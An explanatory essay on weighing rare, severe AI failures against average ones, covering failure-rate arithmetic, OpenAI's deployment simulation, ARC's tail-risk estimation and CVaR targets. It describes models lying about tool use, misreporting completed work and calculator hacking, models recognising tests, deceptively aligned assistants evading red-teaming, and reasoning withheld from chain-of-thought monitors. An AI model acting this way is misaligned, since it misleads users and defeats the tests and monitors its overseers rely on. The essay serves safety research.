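# Designing AI safety measures around the rare dangerous query rather than the average one

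## How a very low failure rate becomes many failures

Developers try to keep an AI model from doing harm by training it to behave well, testing it before release, and checking its inputs and outputs once the public is using it. Much of the evidence on whether these safety measures work is an average, such as the percentage of test questions on which a model gave a harmful answer. A language model (a program that writes text in reply to text) can do very well on such an average and still cause serious harm. A popular model answers so many requests that a one-in-a-million fault occurs every day, and a handful of those faults may matter more than all the others combined.

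A query is one request sent to a model, together with the conversation before it. The failure rate is the share of queries on which the model does a specified harmful thing. The same chatbot will have very different failure rates for different harms, such as giving rude answers and giving usable instructions for making a poison gas.

Users sent OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, more than 2.5 billion queries a day in July 2025, a number OpenAI confirmed to The Verge, according to BGR's *ChatGPT Gets Over 2.5 Billion Prompts Every Day*. TechRadar's *Google should be worried* put the figure at about one billion seven or eight months earlier. The count today is probably a good deal higher, because ChatGPT had somewhat more than 500 million weekly users in July 2025 and 1.2 billion by late September 2026, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). If each user sends about as many queries as before,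 that makes roughly six billion a day. The habits of the newest users could make the true number higher or lower, but OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start. The calculations below use the confirmed 2.5 billion.

### The arithmetic of scale

Suppose a model fails on one query in a million, and each failure is independent of the others. With a failure rate p and n queries, the expected number of failures is n × p, and the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Over a million queries, the expected number is one, but the chance of at least one is about 63% because failures are not evenly spaced. If the model answers a million queries a day, about 37% of days have no failures, 37% have exactly one, and 26% have two or more.

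*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) works through the same example in a footnote and treats the chance of at least one failure as approximately equal to the expected number of failures, which is 1. That approximation holds only when the expected number is far below one. The error doesn't undermine the paper's broader point, because the distinction stops mattering at the scale of a real chatbot. The same model produces about a thousand failures over a billion queries, and about 2,500 a day over ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily queries. At that volume, the chance of a day with no failures is practically zero.

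Real queries do not all carry the same risk. A query's risk, or query risk, is the probability that the model produces the harmful behaviour when it answers that query once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives the chance of at least one failure in a deployment as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where each p is the risk of one query. A million queries with an average risk of one in a million yield one expected failure, however the risk is spread among them. The chance of at least one failure is lowest, at 63%, when every query carries the same risk. It is 100% when one query always fails and the others never do.

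The assumption that failures are independent is less reliable. When somebody posts a wording online that gets past a model's safeguards, other people copy it, and failures come in bunches. If they come a hundred at a time, an average of one failure a day means a hundred failures on about one day in every hundred. A developer who watched the model for a month would most likely see none.

### Three kinds of rarity

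The simplest reason for a low failure rate is that few people send the kind of query on which the model fails. Jones and colleagues use the example of a user who wants to make chlorine gas. A model might often comply with such requests and still have a tiny overall failure rate. If the base rate (the share of all queries that are truly dangerous) is one in 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 real queries has only about a 1% chance of containing at least one dangerous query. A developer who wants to know how the model handles these queries has to write them or search for them.

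Sometimes a query gets a bad answer only rarely. A language model normally picks each next piece of text at random, according to probabilities it has computed, so the same query can get a different answer each time. To measure how much this matters, Angell and colleagues took 313 harmful requests from a benchmark called StrongREJECT, such as a request for help writing an email that tricks people into giving up their banking details. None of the requests was a jailbreak, meaning an input built to make a model give help that its safeguards should block. The researchers gave the requests to five fairly small, safety-trained models whose weights anyone can download. They first took one "greedy" answer per request, in which the model always picks the most probable next piece of text. Then they drew 10,000 random answers per request and had an automated judge score every answer for harmfulness.

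| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B failed on about five of 313 requests when it answered each one once, but on about 230 when it was given enough attempts.

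Some of that increase could come from errors by the judge, which was a fine-tuned language model. If a judge wrongly marked one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, it would have a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 10,000 harmless answers to the same request. But the same judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, so unless it errs much more often on one model's answers than on another's, its mistakes cannot account for most of the 74%. These are also small models, and the percentages should not carry over to the leading chatbots. The general pattern, a query risk that is low but not zero, probably does carry over, since Jones and colleagues found it in Anthropic's Claude models too.

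A failure that is rare on any one attempt can become likely over many attempts. A query with a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer is close to safe for a person who sends it once. Someone who uses a script to send it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting the harmful answer at least once. The chance that someone gets it is about the same when 10,000 people each ask roughly the same thing with no ill intent.

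Sometimes the query and the answer both look ordinary, and only the consequence is rare. For example, a model's advice about a common painkiller might be right for nearly everyone but dangerous for people with an uncommon kidney condition. A judge who reads the exchange would find nothing wrong with it. The harm happens later, to someone who never mentioned the condition, and the developer may never hear of it. Drawing thousands more answers from the model would not help, because they would all look fine, so the developer needs to know what people do with the answers.

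The three kinds of rarity multiply. In an invented example, one query in 100,000 is dangerous, the model answers one dangerous query in 1,000 badly, and one bad answer in 100 leads to a grave outcome. The chance that any given query ends in a grave outcome is then one in ten billion. At 2.5 billion queries a day, that still means 25,000 dangerous queries and 25 bad answers a day, and a grave outcome about every four days. A tenfold improvement at any one of the three stages cuts the number of grave outcomes tenfold, so a developer has some choice about which stage to work on.

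### How far testing can reach

Testing a model many times without seeing a failure can show that its failure rate is low, but only down to a limit given by the rule of three in statistics. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of passing n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p when p is small, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

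A developer therefore needs about three million tests without a failure to show that the failure rate is below one in a million. Jones and colleagues point out that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries. If a model passes 1,000 queries without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.3%, which would mean 7.5 million failures a day across ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily queries in July 2025. To show that ChatGPT would average less than one failure a day, OpenAI would need 7.5 billion tests without a failure, equal to three days of that traffic.

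A model with a true failure rate of exactly one in a million has only a 5% chance of getting through three million tests without a failure, so a model must be much better than the standard to have a good chance of passing. At one failure in ten million, it passes about 74% of the time. The answers also need grading, and an automated judge that raises one false alarm per 10,000 answers would wrongly report about 300 failures, each of which a person would have to check.

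The rule also assumes that the test queries resemble the ones users will send. A developer can get a stronger result from the same number of tests by using only dangerous queries. Suppose that 3,000 clean tests on dangerous queries put the failure rate on such queries below one in 1,000. If only one query in 100,000 is dangerous, and the model never fails in this way on the others, the overall failure rate is below one in 100 million, a far lower bound than three million tests on ordinary queries could give. But the developer has to know how rare dangerous queries are and test with ones that resemble the real ones, and people who want to misuse a model try to send queries the developer did not think of. Statistical methods can also reduce the number of samples needed; Angell and colleagues report matching brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer.

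### Why the number of failures is not enough

So far every failure has counted the same, but some do more harm than others. Severity is how much harm one failure causes, and expected harm is the probability of each failure times its severity, summed over all possible failures. Suppose system A fails once in 1,000 queries and does one unit of harm each time, while system B fails once in ten million queries and does a million units each time. Expected harm per query is 1/1,000 × 1 = 0.001 units for A and 1/10,000,000 × 1,000,000 = 0.1 units for B. B's expected harm is therefore 100 times A's, even though B fails 10,000 times less often.

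In a billion queries, A fails a million times and causes a million units of harm, while B fails 100 times and causes 100 million. Preventing one of B's failures would avoid as much harm as preventing all of A's.

An ordinary test would reverse this ranking and make A look worse. In 1,000 random queries, A has a 63% chance of failing at least once, while B's chance is one in 10,000. Even if a developer ran three million tests on B, there would again be about a 74% chance of seeing no failures. By the rule of three, B's failure rate could then still be as high as one in a million, ten times its true rate. At that rate, B's expected harm would be 1,000 times A's.

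The example depends on the severity it assigns to B. Since B fails 10,000 times less often than A, their expected harm is equal when one of B's failures is 10,000 times worse than one of A's. If it were only 1,000 times worse, B would have a tenth of A's expected harm, and counting failures would have ranked the two correctly. Severity is often harder to estimate than failure rate, because nobody can observe the harm of an event that has not happened yet. The sum also assumes that a million small annoyances add up to one catastrophe, which is open to doubt. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is worse than that will be more worried by B.

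Whether real deployments look more like A or B depends on the tails, or rare extreme ends, of two distributions. The tail of severity consists of the few failures that do the most damage, and the tail of query risk consists of the few queries most likely to cause a failure. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values are common enough to account for much of the total.

A safeguard against rare dangerous queries also makes mistakes. A false positive is a harmless query that the safeguard flags as dangerous, and a false negative is a dangerous query that it lets through. When the base rate of dangerous queries is low, false positives can far outnumber them. If one query in 100,000 is dangerous, a safeguard that wrongly flags 1% of harmless queries will flag about 1,000 of them for every dangerous query.

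There are three main positions on what a developer should do about rare failures. The first is to measure and improve the model's behaviour on ordinary use, where nearly all the queries are and where a developer can see whether a change has worked. The second is to design for the worst cases, because a few grave failures may outweigh everything else, even if that makes the model somewhat less useful to everyone. The third is to apply extra checks only to queries that look dangerous, which leaves most queries unaffected.

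## The case for measuring and improving ordinary use

A developer who focuses on ordinary use tries to measure and reduce how often a model misbehaves in real conversations. The main attraction is that anyone with access to the traffic can check the result. If a developer forecasts that a new model will make up facts in 0.1% of its answers, a count a few weeks after release will show whether the forecast was right. A forecast that a model will cause a catastrophe once in ten years can't be checked this way.

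Most failures that users meet are also ordinary. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour in real ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI released in March 2026. The four most common were making up facts (322 per 100,000 answers), misrepresenting what work the model had completed (259), hiding uncertainty (247) and lying about tool use (207). Extremist content appeared in about five answers per 100,000. These rates don't measure how much harm each failure did, but at one answer in 310, someone who asks ten questions a day would get made-up facts about once a month.

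Developers have mostly tested models on queries chosen for their difficulty, and these tests reveal little about how often failures occur in ordinary use. OpenAI takes its "challenging prompts" from real conversations in which earlier models did badly. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, warns that error rates on these queries "are not representative of average production traffic". In figures from Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.4 gave an unsafe answer to 16.9% of the hard queries about violence and 6.7% of those about sexual content. In real traffic, however, disallowed sexual content was eight times as common as disallowed violent content (110 against 14 per 100,000 answers). If the two kinds of failure do equal harm, a developer who set priorities by the hard queries would work on violence first, even though sexual content was the bigger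 problem.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Counting failures in real traffic has an obvious drawback, which is that users have already met the failures by the time anyone counts them. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way around this, called Deployment Simulation. It has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, after removing identifying details. Keep each conversation up to that message and throw away the rest, including the old answer.
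2. Have the candidate model (the one awaiting release) write a new answer.
3. Run an automated audit over the new answers to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet, and add any to the list.
4. Have another model grade every answer for each kind of misbehaviour on the list. The share of answers that fail is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

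The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excluded temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, API queries, and anything with a file attached. Someone with bad intentions might well prefer a temporary chat or the API, so the sample could underrepresent the queries that worry people most.

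For GPT-5.4, the researchers publicly pre-registered their forecasts for all 20 behaviours before looking at the outcomes. They filed a first set on March 6, before the release, then made the simulation more realistic and filed a revised set on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21, so the revised forecasts were blind even though they came after the release. The forecasts for the earlier models were all retrospective.

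### How accurate the forecasts were

The median error was a factor of 1.5, which for a behaviour that occurs ten times in 100,000 answers means a forecast of 15 or about 7. The largest errors were around tenfold, and one was 21-fold. The table gives some of the GPT-5.4 results from Williams and colleagues, per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
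|---|---|---|---|
| Making up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The method did best here at forecasting lying about tools. The rate tripled from one model to the next, and the simulation forecast the new rate to within 5%, while a developer who assumed no change would have been off by a factor of three. The method did worst on calculator hacking, in which the model opens its web browser to do arithmetic and presents the result as if it had run a search. The simulation forecast a large fall in the rate, but it rose.

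The assumption that rates will stay the same as last time is hard to beat. The simulation came closer than last time's rate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but it was no better on the average score that the researchers had registered as their main test. It was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most need to know about these larger changes, but nobody can tell beforehand which behaviours will change that much.

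The simulation did better at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Across three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them (92%), while OpenAI's hard queries did so for seven (54%). Three of the hard queries' six misses were for extremist content, where every model had a perfect score, so the test gave no direction. With only 13 cases, the simulation's true accuracy could be as low as 64%. Even so, a developer deciding whether to release a model would prefer the simulation to the hard queries.

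Most of the big errors seem fixable. To find their source, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, so that any difference from the real rates had to come from the simulation's technical set-up and not from changes in what people ask. They estimate that with a perfect set-up, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

The audit for unlisted misbehaviour has one success so far. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the audit would have caught it before release. But the researchers already knew about the behaviour when they ran the check, and they describe it as relatively common, so this success is weak evidence that the audit would catch something rarer.

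### Why models rarely take replayed traffic for a test

If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, testing will make it look safer than it is. To see how easily a model could tell tests from real use, Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into the two groups. It classed 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. For six groups of traditional tests, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%.

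The replayed conversations pass for real use because everything before the final answer is real. Traditional tests tend to have a recognisable format, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations that GPT-5.2 misclassified as tests came mostly from people trying out what the model could do or getting help with schoolwork.

The researchers also searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for remarks about a safety evaluation. These appeared in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of replayed ones, and 26.8% of transcripts from tests for scheming (secretly working against the developer). In these comparisons GPT-5.2 continued its own old conversations, but a candidate model has to continue conversations from an older model. A sufficiently capable candidate might detect that the earlier replies don't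 sound like its own.

Agents are harder to replay, because they act on files and websites that have since changed, and because an untested model with live tools could do real damage. OpenAI therefore has a second model simulate the tools, with access to the original transcript and a copy of the code as it stood at the time. A judge shown one real and one simulated transcript picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would give. OpenAI has kept using the approach, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks produced about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, received.

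### What the simulation misses

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. ChatGPT received 2.5 billion queries a day in July 2025, so a failure just below that rate would happen about 12,500 times a day.

Misbehaviour nobody has thought of must be more common than known misbehaviour for an audit to detect it reliably. The researchers audited about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations and assumed they would notice any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times. A behaviour that occurs once in 35,000 conversations would appear 20 times on average in a sample that size, with a half-percent chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They found nothing new in GPT-5.4, which on their assumptions rules out new misbehaviour above that rate but not rarer misbehaviour.

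Williams and colleagues note that if a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing it. They therefore say that red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model fail) and specific analysis of tail risks are still necessary. They suggest that later versions could oversample risky conversations and then correct for the oversampling.

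The method has another weakness, unrelated to rarity. The graders detect some kinds of deception by reading the chain of thought, which works only when models write down what they are doing. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. If that trend continues, the measured rate of deception could fall while the real rate stays the same.

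### A version for outside researchers

Only OpenAI can replay its own traffic, but WildChat, a collection of a million conversations, is public. Its creators gathered the conversations in 2023 and 2024 by giving people free access to older OpenAI models if they agreed to share their chats. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the same method on about 100,000 of these conversations. They had recent OpenAI models write new final answers and compared the failure rates with those in real traffic.

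The forecasts from WildChat were good, considering that its conversations were two to three years old. In the version of the experiment that Williams and colleagues report, the average error was 2.4-fold, against 1.75-fold with OpenAI's own recent data. The forecasts were right about which of two models was better 64% of the time, which is above chance but too low to base a release on. Errors were about 37 times larger on the six behaviours most closely tied to agents, such as misrepresenting completed work, than on the rest. Most WildChat conversations are short, and two-thirds of the sample had no more than two user messages.

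Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat queries to rank 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models in both rankings, theirs agreed almost perfectly with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations to draw out serious misbehaviour such as deception. Models that behave well in ordinary chats may also behave well when the stakes are high. Alternatively, Petri's overall scores may also mostly reflect common failures, in which case we can learn little from the agreement about the grave ones. Sheahan and Carroll say they don't know which explanation is right.

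### Counting people in crisis

Measuring ordinary use can uncover serious harm if the harm isn't too rare. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated what share of users show signs of a mental-health crisis. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, and the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts the first two shares into numbers of people. The third number is calculated the same way.

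| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The message figure in the second row is broader than the user figure because it also includes suicidal thoughts and implicit signs. Some people appear in more than one row.

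To get these numbers, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like, had clinicians review the guides, and used them to detect cases in real traffic. The company warns that the estimates may change substantially. When cases are this rare, even a small error rate can make many of the flags wrong. If one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector catches all of those but wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others, about half of its flags will be wrong.

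OpenAI then retrained the model and estimated that answers falling short of its guidelines became 65% less common in conversations about psychosis, mania and suicide, and about 80% less common in those about emotional attachment. The announcement doesn't give the remaining rates, but Williams and colleagues later reported rates for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Per 100,000 answers, 3.7 broke OpenAI's rules on self-harm, 5.2 broke those on mental health and 32.1 broke those on emotional reliance. Clinicians can disagree about what counts as a bad answer, and in OpenAI's reviews they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. Still, suicide is one of the gravest harms a person can suffer, and here a developer could find the problem, work on it and measure the change.

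### The case against planning for the worst

OpenAI's researchers want work on tail risks to continue alongside their method. Other writers doubt that worst cases are a good guide. In *Probability Neglect*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2002) argues that when a possible outcome provokes strong emotion, people focus on how bad it is and largely ignore how likely it is. When asked how much they would pay to avoid an electric shock, they respond mainly to the shock itself rather than its probability. The resulting precautions can do harm too, and Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, mention people who drive because they are afraid to fly, even though driving is more dangerous. Neither paper is about AI, but a chatbot helping someone make a biological weapon is the kind of vivid outcome they describe.

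The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply a related argument to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They consider it unworkable to set AI policy by multiplying each outcome's probability by its value and adding up the results. A sound probability needs either a record of similar past events, as in car insurance, or a precise model of the process, as in poker. Neither exists for an AI catastrophe, so the estimates are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude. Even with better probabilities, the value people put on an outcome would depend on their morals, and it is unclear how to value a restriction on freedom that reasonable people could reject. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" if further research might show that it is zero, and they regard catastrophic misalignment (a powerful AI system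 acting disastrously against its makers' intentions) as the most speculative risk they discuss.

Worry about a rare catastrophe can also absorb any amount of effort. By the rule of three, no number of clean tests brings the upper limit on a failure rate to zero. If someone puts the harm of a catastrophe at a billion units, the expected harm could still be as high as 1,000 units per query after three million clean tests, and 100 after 30 million. In a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan ask people who favour restrictions on AI to specify where they would stop, and expect the demands to keep escalating if they can't. They are writing about governments, but it is also fair to ask a developer what evidence would justify removing a safeguard.

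Narayanan and Kapoor would rather monitor how people use AI and make society more resilient. A model asked for a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from fraud, so they would put the main defences in email filters and browsers. They also think that entrenched bias, job losses and the erosion of trust matter far more than catastrophes if AI develops as they expect. This only partly supports a focus on ordinary use, because counting bad answers would also miss most of those harms.

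The argument has some gaps. Nobody can show that a probability is low if nobody can estimate it. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, grants that concrete evidence may come too late. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects setting aside "speculative" risks as a class. Sunstein does not oppose precaution, and his *Worst-Case Scenarios* treats underreaction as a serious problem too.

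The argument is strongest against kinds of catastrophe that nobody has observed. It is much weaker against requests for help with poison gas, which people do send and a developer can collect, test and count. Narayanan and Kapoor expect dangerous systems to be noticed early, because organisations try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. Those trials should catch a system that misreads instructions every day, but one that fails on a single query in ten million would very probably pass them all.

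## The case for designing around the worst cases

A model that fails on one query in ten million can do well on every ordinary measurement and still cause harm that nobody can put right. The argument for designing around such failures has four premises:

1. Some failures cannot be undone.
2. One such failure can do more harm than any number of good answers can make up for.
3. Training a model to do well on average puts little pressure on events that almost never come up in training.
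4. A large deployment makes rare events happen.

If all four are true, better average behaviour won't reliably prevent the worst failures, and a developer has to work on them directly.

Given enough queries, even a rare failure will almost certainly happen if its rate isn't zero, and some harms, such as deaths, are permanent. But the argument for designing around the worst cases also needs evidence that a single failure of an AI model can do enough harm to outweigh the ordinary failures, and that training neglects rare events as badly as the argument assumes.

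Training adjusts a model to reduce its average error on the examples it sees. A situation that comes up once in ten million queries will probably be missing from a million training examples, so training won't directly penalise a bad response to it. The model may still respond well, because what it learns from common situations often carries over to rare ones. For example, a model that has learned to refuse requests for one poison will probably refuse requests for a similar one.

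How far those lessons apply is an empirical question, and the early evidence was discouraging. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research group FAR.AI, points out that even superhuman game-playing systems, such as AlphaZero, were highly vulnerable to opponents who looked for their weaknesses. It raises the possibility that worst-case reliability will keep lagging behind average ability.

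### Christiano's two scores

Much of this thinking goes back to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. His *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once. Its example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian.

Christiano proposed judging a learning system by two separate numbers, the probability that it causes a catastrophe and the reward it earns if it doesn't. If these were combined into a single score, enough good work could make up for a catastrophe.

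In Christiano's set-up, the developer has a judge who can decide whether any record of the system's behaviour, real or invented, is catastrophic. The judge is available during training but not in real use, where there is no time to ask. With unlimited access to the judge, the developer could search through every possible situation, train the system on any case where it caused a catastrophe, and start again. Christiano notes that this process provably ends if the system is a competent learner.

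There are too many possible situations to test them all. Even a 20-word query drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10⁸⁰ possible versions. A practical substitute is to train a second system, the adversary, to invent situations in which the first one causes a catastrophe. The first system is put into real use only after the adversary has failed a set number of times in a row. This method, called adversarial training, relies on the hope that the adversary will find any catastrophic situation the real world might produce. Christiano didn't think adversarial training could work on its own.

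Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* describes when good average performance is enough. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that a developer can notice bad behaviour and retrain the system before anything irreversible happens. Let ρ be the largest loss one decision can cause, k the number of decisions the system makes before the developer can retrain it on the results, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that does what its developers want, within a constant multiple of ρk√T. If T grows fourfold, this limit only doubles, so the limit on the average loss per decision halves, and early mistakes hardly matter over a long deployment.

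But the limit means little unless ρk, the damage the system could do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. If one decision can destroy most of what people care about, the system can stay within the limit and still cause a disaster that retraining comes too late to prevent. This makes the irreversibility premise more precise, since averages stop being a good guide when the system can do too much damage before it is retrained. The proof applies only to a simple class of learning problems, those with convex losses, though Christiano gives informal reasons to expect something similar for neural networks.

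Christiano also warns that low stakes don't guarantee safety. Even if every big change took thousands of small steps, AI could make things much worse through steps that people didn't understand. A developer who guarded only against sudden disasters would miss this gradual harm.

The distinction influenced later work on reliability. In a 2022 AXRP interview about one such project, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler credits Christiano with dividing the alignment problem into the difficulty of overseeing a system's work and the need to avoid catastrophes.

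### Why a search that finds nothing proves little

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) develops the argument with an imaginary AI engineering assistant that reads a project description and suggests an action. The assistant must never suggest anything that leads to large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. The paper counts destroying all life on Earth as a catastrophe but not a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian, which is a higher bar than Christiano set in 2016.

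ARC supposes that the developer has a catastrophe detector, C, with a reasonable chance of catching any catastrophic suggestion, and that an assistant could be useful without ever setting C off. The developer can use C in training, but running it on every suggestion afterwards would cost too much. The developer wants to know the probability that C(M(x)) = 1, meaning that the detector goes off on the assistant's suggestion M(x), when the project description x comes from a given distribution.

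The usual approach is to have a red team search for descriptions that produce catastrophic suggestions, and to train the assistant until those descriptions no longer work. ARC gives three reasons this could fail. Users might stumble on descriptions the red team never considered. Attackers might search with more resources than the red team had, and ARC points out that people often jailbreak AI systems soon after release. The assistant might also deliberately behave well whenever it suspects it is in training.

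Even a billion red-team attempts without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of three in a billion, by the rule of three. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) therefore wants to estimate the red team's chance of success from the model's internal workings, without needing an input that makes the model fail. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later update from ARC, still presents this as a hope.

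The hardest case is a "deceptively aligned" assistant, one with harmful aims that pretends to be harmless. A red team is more likely to find an ordinary flaw the more it searches. But a deceptive assistant that recognises the search will pass just as a safe one would, so a clean result is only weak evidence that an assistant is safe.

Making tests look exactly like real use would help, and OpenAI came close by replaying real conversations, but such tests could still miss very rare failures. ARC notes that a model could act catastrophically at random, with a constant probability too low to show up in training. If that probability were one in a billion per query, ten million test queries would have a 1% chance of catching the behavior, while ChatGPT's traffic in July 2025 would have triggered it two or three times a day.

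ARC also argues that a deceptive assistant will occasionally fail to recognise a test, which gives it a small but real chance of acting catastrophically during one. A harmless assistant's chance should be far lower, because a catastrophe is too complicated to cause by accident. Even a rough estimate of the probability could tell the two apart. This wouldn't work if the assistant was waiting for a signal that testers cannot produce, such as the solution to an unsolved cryptographic puzzle.

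The plan also needs the detector, which ARC doesn't know how to build. ARC suggests using a weaker but trusted AI to check what the assistant proposes, but admits that a much smarter assistant might disguise a catastrophe too well for the checker to notice. The argument is a reason to treat clean tests as weak evidence that a model isn't deceptive, but it is no reason to think that any particular model is.

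### Four possible targets

People who want to design for bad cases still have to choose what to minimise. Suppose a model answers n queries and causes harms h₁, h₂, …, hₙ. The table compares four targets for two invented models that each answer 1,000 queries. The steady model does one unit of harm on every query, while the erratic model does 1,000 units on one query and none on the rest.

| Target | Formula | Steady model | Erratic model |
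|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n | 1 | 1 |
| 99.9% quantile | Smallest t for which at least 99.9% of the harms are ≤ t | 1 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst 0.1% | Average of the largest 0.1% of the harms | 1 | 1,000 |
| Maximum | Largest of h₁, …, hₙ | 1 | 1,000 |

The two models have the same mean harm, but the erratic one scores better on the quantile because 999 of its 1,000 answers do no harm and the remaining answer lies just beyond the cut-off. Quantiles are useful where the worst outcomes are merely annoying. A comment on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* mentions that engineers who keep online services running often measure percentile latency, such as the waiting time that 99% of requests don't exceed. For safety, the size of the worst 0.1% of harms matters most, and the quantile ignores it.

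CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average harm within a chosen worst share of cases. If that share is α and Q(u) is the harm at quantile u, then CVaR = (1/α) × ∫ Q(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1. In the example, the worst 0.1% is a single query, so CVaR equals the maximum harm. The worst 1% is ten queries, and their average harm is 1 for the steady model and 100 for the erratic one. At 100%, CVaR equals the mean.

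The maximum harm is rarely a useful target for a developer, though it sounds like the safest one. A language model normally gives every possible next piece of text at least a tiny probability, so any text it could write, however harmful, might appear in answer to any query. The maximum over all possible answers is therefore the same for a safer model as for a more dangerous one. Over a finite sample, the maximum depends on a single query and can only rise as the sample grows. A developer can lower the true maximum by restricting what the system can do, for example by letting it answer only yes or no, but such limits make the system much less useful.

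CVaR avoids these problems, but the developer has to choose a level, which determines, among other things, how much of the traffic counts as the tail. At 2.5 billion queries a day, the worst 0.1% is 2.5 million queries, so one catastrophe would be averaged with nearly 2.5 million lesser failures. To focus on the worst 25 queries a day, a developer would have to set the level at one in 100 million, where there is almost no data.

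Designing around the worst cases also commits a developer to accepting more total harm in exchange for a milder tail. Suppose a safeguard halves the erratic model's one disaster, from 1,000 units to 500, but adds two units of inconvenience to every query. CVaR at the worst 0.1% falls from 1,000 to 502, while total harm rises from 1,000 to 2,500. A developer who minimises CVaR would therefore adopt a safeguard that one who minimises the mean would reject. Adopting it makes sense only if 1,000 units of harm in one place are much worse than the same amount spread thinly. That is plausible if the concentrated harm is deaths in one town and the spread-out harm is minor delays across a country, but then the developer should probably have given the deaths more units to begin with.

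A low enough mean would also control the tail. When harms can't be negative, CVaR is never more than the mean divided by α, so a mean of 0.001 units guarantees a CVaR of at most one unit at the worst 0.1%. But the true mean is hard to measure. If the erratic model answered 100 random queries, there would be a 90% chance of seeing no harm, in which case the developer would estimate the mean at zero. Much of the case for looking at the tail is therefore about measurement, and it holds even for someone who cares only about total harm.

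### Severity thresholds in law and company rules

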